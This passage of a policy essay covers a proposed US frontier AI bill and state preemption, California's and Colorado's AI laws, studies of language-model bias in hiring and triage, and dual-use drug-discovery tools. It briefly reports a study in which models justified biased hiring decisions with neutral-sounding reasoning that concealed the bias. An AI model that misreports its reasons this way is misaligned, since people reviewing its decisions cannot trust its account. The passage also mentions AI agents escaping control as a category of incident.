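According to a summary of the introduced bill by Trahan's office, Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting. States could keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and rules on their own purchases and use of AI.

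The bill would therefore override much of SB 53. New York City's law on hiring tools would probably survive because it requires employers to get an audit and imposes no duties on developers. Most of Colorado's new act would survive for the same reason. Colorado's requirement that developers document their systems for employers and other deployers should also survive, if courts read section 9 as covering only catastrophic risk.

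The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's and leaves out discrimination in the same way. It does add help with making or releasing a cyber weapon, which would close the gap for attacks that people direct. The duties increase with a developer's size:

| Developer | Revenue and spending on AI development | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
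| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The bill counts spending over the previous 36 months. A young company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would be large under this bill but not under SB 53. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, while SB 53 gives California no comparable power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day.

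Verification organisations would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. They would have to put some value on a disaster whose probability nobody can yet measure. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that developers would make this judgement first, when deciding whether to release a model. Developers would earn the profits from a release, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a disaster.

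ARI also warns that section 9, as drafted, could extend to state laws on AI's dangers to patients and consumers. The summary by Trahan's office shows one way this could happen. It lists "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting". A court could read "catastrophic-risk" as limiting every item or only the first. If it limits only the first, a state could not require the developer of a sepsis alarm to get an independent audit or report missed cases.

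The narrower reading is more natural, given the bill's subject and the laws it preserves. But the exception for rules on use protects the duties states place on hospitals and employers, and gives less protection to laws aimed at software developers. Many faults originate with the developer, as Epic's sepsis model showed. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that section 9 applies only to catastrophic risks from frontier models.

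Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, supports the bill because it limits preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules themselves address, according to a release from Trahan's office. Even perfect drafting would not resolve ARI's objections to the timing. Preemption would begin immediately, although a market of qualified verification organisations could take years to develop. Preemption would also have no end date, unlike the three-year clause in the June draft.

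### The bill after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would allow state laws to be more protective than the federal law, but not less. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, a state could require a report within 48 hours.

Courts would find it harder to compare laws that are stronger in different ways. If a state demanded faster reports but no independent audit, a judge would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time. A floor would also give companies less of the uniformity that CCIA wants. But it would make section 9 much less of a threat to laws protecting patients, since a stricter state law would survive even if a court read the section broadly.

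Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The introduced version was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

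They would then have a more favourable Congress, with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both figures are below the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a floor that preserves stricter state laws may not meet that description.

Anthropic has published a draft safety bill, which Baker Botts analysed in November. A developer may know better than legislators which rules are practical, but it also benefits from rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, government power to stop dangerous releases, and rules on who pays for harm.

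### California's November recommendations

California may strengthen SB 53 before Congress acts. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a frontier bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November.

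The report's proposals would change SB 53 from a law that makes companies disclose their own standards into one that sets standards for them. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes baseline rules written by the state, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The proposals would also let California limit the use of AI in designing more powerful AI. Some experts think this makes systems more dangerous, and it could leave people understanding less about how a new model works.

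Under a California proposal, officials could order the immediate shutdown of a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the developer could ask a court to block the order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

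The state would also give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and would require them to report more kinds of incidents. Those changes are meant to address events that SB 53 can miss, in which an AI agent escapes without injuring anyone.

Auditors may not be independent enough if developers choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report therefore suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness, because employers choose and pay their own bias auditors.

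The recommendations have no legal force. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for the new laws, and that four legislators had already drafted bills. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call a special session, which would let the laws take effect immediately. Becerra has called the report "a starting point" and says he wants independent verification, full incident reporting and real power to shut models down.

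The proposals focus on frontier models, but two related laws are broader. Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organisations that check AI systems and models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both laws could help people who audit hiring tools as well as those who test frontier models, though neither would by itself require an employer to order an audit.

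### Whether frontier rules advanced at the expense of rules on decisions

Since 2025, three states have passed laws on frontier AI models, while Colorado has dropped its duty of care and federal agencies have pulled back from disparate-impact enforcement. The EU also delayed its requirements for hiring tools but kept those for the most capable models. These changes can give the impression that governments have replaced protection against present harms with protection against possible future ones.

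In 2024, Colorado passed its broad law on AI-assisted decisions, and Governor Newsom vetoed California's frontier AI bill. Two years later, Colorado had weakened its law and Newsom was reviving parts of the bill.

Frontier bills have also continued to fail. Utah's HB 286 used the same thresholds as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without opposition. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then told the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it.

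Not every state weakened its rules on automated decisions. Illinois's employment law took effect in 2026, California's privacy rules begin in 2027, and Newsom signed bills in September 2026 that included protections for workers. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Colorado retreated from a law that had never taken effect, so its residents lost a protection they had been promised but did not yet have.

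Counting new laws is also misleading because the two subjects began with different amounts of existing law. Employers were already liable for discrimination when they began using software, but few laws required frontier developers to explain how they would prevent a disaster. SB 53 filled part of that gap. Congress has still not passed a comparable law, so federal regulation of frontier models consists mainly of proposals.

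Protection against biased decisions has declined in some places. Colorado will not require employers to assess whether their hiring scores discriminate, and federal agencies are less likely to investigate those employers than they were in 2024. California, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish their findings.

None of this shows that frontier laws caused the decline. Different legislatures made most of the decisions, and Colorado did not give up its duty of care in return for a frontier law. The Trump administration opposed both Colorado's law on decisions made with AI and Utah's frontier bill, which is better evidence that the two kinds of regulation shared an opponent than that one displaced the other.

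## Systems that fall on both sides of the line

Some systems do not fit neatly into either set of rules. A recruiter can ask a frontier model to rank job applicants, and a small program that only designs molecules could help someone make a weapon.

### Language models that read CVs

Researchers test a language model for bias in hiring by giving it CVs that are identical except for the name, which suggests the applicant's race or gender. Any consistent difference in the model's answers therefore comes from the name.

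Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that three embedding models favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. The models favoured White men's names over Black men's names in every test that compared the two. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan put different names on 554 CVs, compared these with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of CVs most similar to each description.

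These percentages show how often the difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in ordinary text as the Black men's names, roughly matching the population. When the researchers used equally rare White names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been reacting largely to rarity, but that would still disadvantage real Black applicants if their names are rarer.

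Newer chat models give different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to answer yes or no to whether an applicant should get a screening call. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American vacancies. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. White names therefore had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a field experiment in which people at large American companies handled the applications.

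None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation of models, and a preference for Black applicants is also unequal treatment.

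A model that looks neutral in such a simple test may not stay neutral in use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models that showed little bias when the instructions warned against it. When the prompts also included details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing names did not solve this, because the models also reacted to a candidate's college. The models' written reasoning justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms and did not reveal the bias.

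Karvonen and Marks reduced the gap to below 2.5% by adjusting the numbers inside the model that correspond to race and gender. This requires access to those numbers. A company that rents a closed model over the internet usually doesn't have that access, so it would depend on the developer to make the adjustment.

Other studies differ even on the direction of the bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's. It also cites an audit in which the order of the candidates affected the answers about as much as their demographic group did. An employer therefore can't rely on a published test of the same model. It has to test its own product, with its own instructions and vacancies, and repeat the test when the developer updates the model.

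Some products only summarise CVs for a recruiter. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly one million summaries by four models. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the evaluative wording shifted slightly, mostly in a minority of extreme cases. When another language model made simulated hiring decisions from these summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions rather than consistently worse for one group. The impact ratios that New York City requires could miss this. If a change of name means that 50 Black applicants lose an interview and 50 other Black applicants gain one, the group's selection rate stays the same even though the change affected 100 people.

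A human reviewer may not correct these errors. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs with advice from simulated AI models. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants picked White and non-White applicants equally often when they had no AI advice or neutral advice, but biased advice changed their choices. Recruiters who know the job may resist biased advice more than participants in this online exercise did, but the result is consistent with the experiment in which a biased model misled clinicians.

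### Job interviews by a voice agent

The best evidence from real hiring concerns a different task, interviewing. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. The agent used a language model to ask questions and follow up on answers. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's score on a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

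Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter. The AI group was also 17% more likely to be hired and still be in the job after a month, though much of that increase comes from the extra offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month, which suggests that the additional hires were at least as suitable as the others. In a later revision, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

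Applicants did not seem to mind being interviewed by an AI, and 78% of those who had a choice picked it. In a survey, 3.30% of people in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the other group. But 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Even if applicants benefit on average, people whose accents or disabilities make them harder for the software to understand could be worse off.

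Recruiters judged one group on interviews they had conducted themselves and the other on interviews the AI had conducted, and they may have been more generous to applicants they had not met. The partner company had no role in the analysis, although Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position there after the study ended. He said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that the current technology probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

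In the trial, the voice agent collected information and people made the decisions, so the results don't contradict the CV experiments. The trial shows that a general-purpose model can improve one stage of hiring, and a ban on language models in recruitment would prevent that improvement.

### Triage and sentencing

Emergency departments triage patients on arrival, sorting them by urgency. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether language models triage men and women differently. They built 9,346 pairs of case descriptions from a Boston hospital's records, changing only the patient's gender and first name within each pair. Five models rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale.

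The rating changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. When DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings differed, it gave the woman the less urgent one about twice as often as the man. Nemotron-3-Super changed its ratings most often, but almost equally in both directions. Much of its problem may therefore be inconsistency rather than a preference for one gender, though inconsistent ratings can still leave seriously ill patients waiting.

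DeepSeek's ratings were also almost equally well calibrated for men and women when the researchers compared them with later hospital admissions. Like COMPAS, it passed one test of fairness and failed another. Asking the models to reason step by step made them agree less with the hospital's ratings. Hiding the patient's name, age and gender worked much better for Gemini-3-Flash, whose rate of changed ratings fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% when it rated the same case twice. But age can matter medically, so a hospital could not always hide it safely.

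These were written cases, so no patient waited longer because of them. Accuracy is a separate obstacle. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with doctors' decisions on 39,375 patients in Greece. Even the best models agreed with the doctors only moderately.

Patients can also ask a chatbot directly. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a test of ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies. No hospital or insurer is involved when a patient consults a chatbot, so laws about organisations' decisions offer the patient little protection.

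Besides the Dane County estimate for Llama 3, the evidence in criminal justice includes *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested the fairness of 16 language models acting as judges. It used about 177,100 case descriptions that varied details such as a party's gender. The paper reports widespread inconsistency and bias, and warns that its methods should not replace human decisions in real courts. Like the triage study, it measures how models respond when prompted, and it does not count defendants whom a model has harmed.

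### Who becomes responsible

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties for the new use. The original provider must cooperate and supply the information the company needs, unless it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

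If a Paris shop buys an ordinary office chatbot and sets it up to rank job applicants, the shop would probably be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. Few shops could write the technical records for a system they did not build, so they may turn to products made for hiring instead. Lawyers could still dispute whether one manager who types in a few CVs has changed the system's intended purpose.

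A software vendor that builds a ranking product on somebody else's model is the provider under the Act's ordinary definition, even without Article 25, because it develops the system and sells it under its own name. The model's developer keeps its separate duties for the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a vendor that trains the model further takes on those duties only if it changes the model substantially, meaning that the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute.

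According to National Law Review, Colorado's SB 26-189 excludes a general-purpose language model if nobody has specifically configured or marketed it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. A hiring product built on the model fails the first condition.

The Paris shop's behaviour would be harder to deal with in Denver. An employer there that pasted CVs into an ordinary chatbot, in breach of the developer's policy, could argue that the chatbot was still excluded and that it had no duty to notify applicants. The attorney general could reply that instructions for ranking applicants count as configuring the model. The employer's reading would let it escape a duty by breaking a contract, which is a good reason for the attorney general to reject that reading in the rules due by January 2027. Discrimination law would apply under either reading.

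The act also leaves out systems that only summarise or organise information for human review, as long as they produce no score, ranking or other inference that materially affects the outcome. A vendor could try to avoid the act by replacing a score with a written summary. The experiment by Nghiem and colleagues shows the weakness of this distinction, since a summary can describe one of two identical candidates more favourably without giving either a score.

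### One model in Denver and Paris

Suppose a Californian developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trained a language model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and released it in 2026. The developer licenses the model to a vendor whose product ranks job applicants. A retailer uses the product to fill vacancies in Denver and Paris.

| Party | Main duties | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Document the model for the vendor and publish a summary of the training data | AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025 |
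| Developer | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | AI Act, Articles 52 and 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Developer | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model, and report critical safety incidents | California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| Vendor | Describe the product's uses, known harmful uses, training data and limits, and explain how to review its results | Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 |
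| Vendor | Manage risks, check data for bias, make human oversight possible, certify compliance and register the product | AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Retailer, for Denver jobs | Give notice, explain a rejection within 30 days, and allow correction of data and human review | Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 |
| Retailer, for Paris jobs | Follow the vendor's instructions, assign a trained overseer, inform applicants and explain decisions on request | AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

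The developer's duties depend on the size of the model, which is 30 times the EU threshold and three times California's, so they would be the same whatever the vendor used the model for. These duties don't require the developer to check whether the model ranks applicants fairly, unless the developer decides that discrimination is a systemic risk under the Code of Practice. The vendor and retailer have duties because they use the model to rank applicants, and would have the same duties if the model were much smaller.

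Colorado's exclusion puts the developer in a difficult position. If its licence lets the vendor rank applicants, its policy does not forbid consequential decisions, so it may lose the exclusion and owe documentation under the Colorado act too. If its policy forbids such uses, it has to turn away hiring companies or let them break the contract. The choice also affects who is liable for discrimination, since a developer that licensed its model for ranking applicants would struggle to argue that the use was unintended. National Law Review reports that neither side can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other.

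An applicant's rights depend more on where the job is than on where the applicant lives. Colorado's act covers anyone assessed by a business operating in the state for an opportunity there, so a Parisian who applies for the Denver job has the same right to an explanation as a local applicant. A Denver resident who applies for the Paris job would have to wait 11 months longer for the AI Act's protections, and that act's exemption for systems already on the market could free the vendor from its high-risk duties indefinitely.

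For human review to be "meaningful" in Colorado, the reviewer must consider the original evidence and not simply accept the system's output. The experiment with 528 participants suggests that this last condition will be the hardest to meet. A reviewer who assessed the CV before seeing the ranking would be less influenced by it, though the act does not appear to require that order.

### Specialised tools that could cause a catastrophe

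A tool can also be too narrow to be covered by the laws on frontier models and still be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described such a case in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their software proposes molecules that might work as medicines, and normally avoids those it predicts will be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, they had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted would be even more poisonous.

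The researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. An attacker would also have to obtain the ingredients, produce the substance safely, and spread it. Governments and terrorists already know of deadly nerve agents, so learning of more may add little. New compounds would be more worrying if they let someone avoid the official lists of controlled chemicals. The experiment is good evidence that a harmless tool can be easy to redirect, but weak evidence about how much closer it brings anyone to a usable weapon.

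Neither kind of AI law clearly covers this software. It has one narrow purpose, so it is not a general-purpose model under EU law or a foundation model under California's. It makes no decisions about people, and drug discovery is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The AI Act also exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research.

Biological design tools raise the same problem. These models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures and predict or propose new ones, usually to find medicines or vaccines. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues cite an assessment that rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone can download and alter them. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. The misuse ratings are expert judgements of what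 a tool could contribute, not measurements of uplift. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did measure uplift, but it tested only general-purpose models.

Even large biological models fall below the compute thresholds. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual formula for language models, its training took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one forty-fifth of California's. Its developers voluntarily left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

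A lower threshold for one field would catch more of these models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 used about 22 times that lower amount. The order would still have missed Urbina's software, which worked with chemicals and needed little computing. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover a great many university projects, most of them harmless.

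The two kinds of system are also starting to work together. An agent running on a frontier model can operate a specialised tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it. If the frontier model gave expert-level help in making a weapon, SB 53 would count that as a catastrophic risk for its developer to assess. The law would not apply if a trained chemist made the same weapon with the same tool but without the frontier model.

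Governments can instead regulate the later steps, whatever software someone used to plan them. Treaties and national laws already restrict many ingredients of chemical weapons, and many companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) that existing screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. They worked with the software's suppliers on an update that caught most of them. The researchers did not produce the redesigned proteins, so their study does not show how many would have been harmful.
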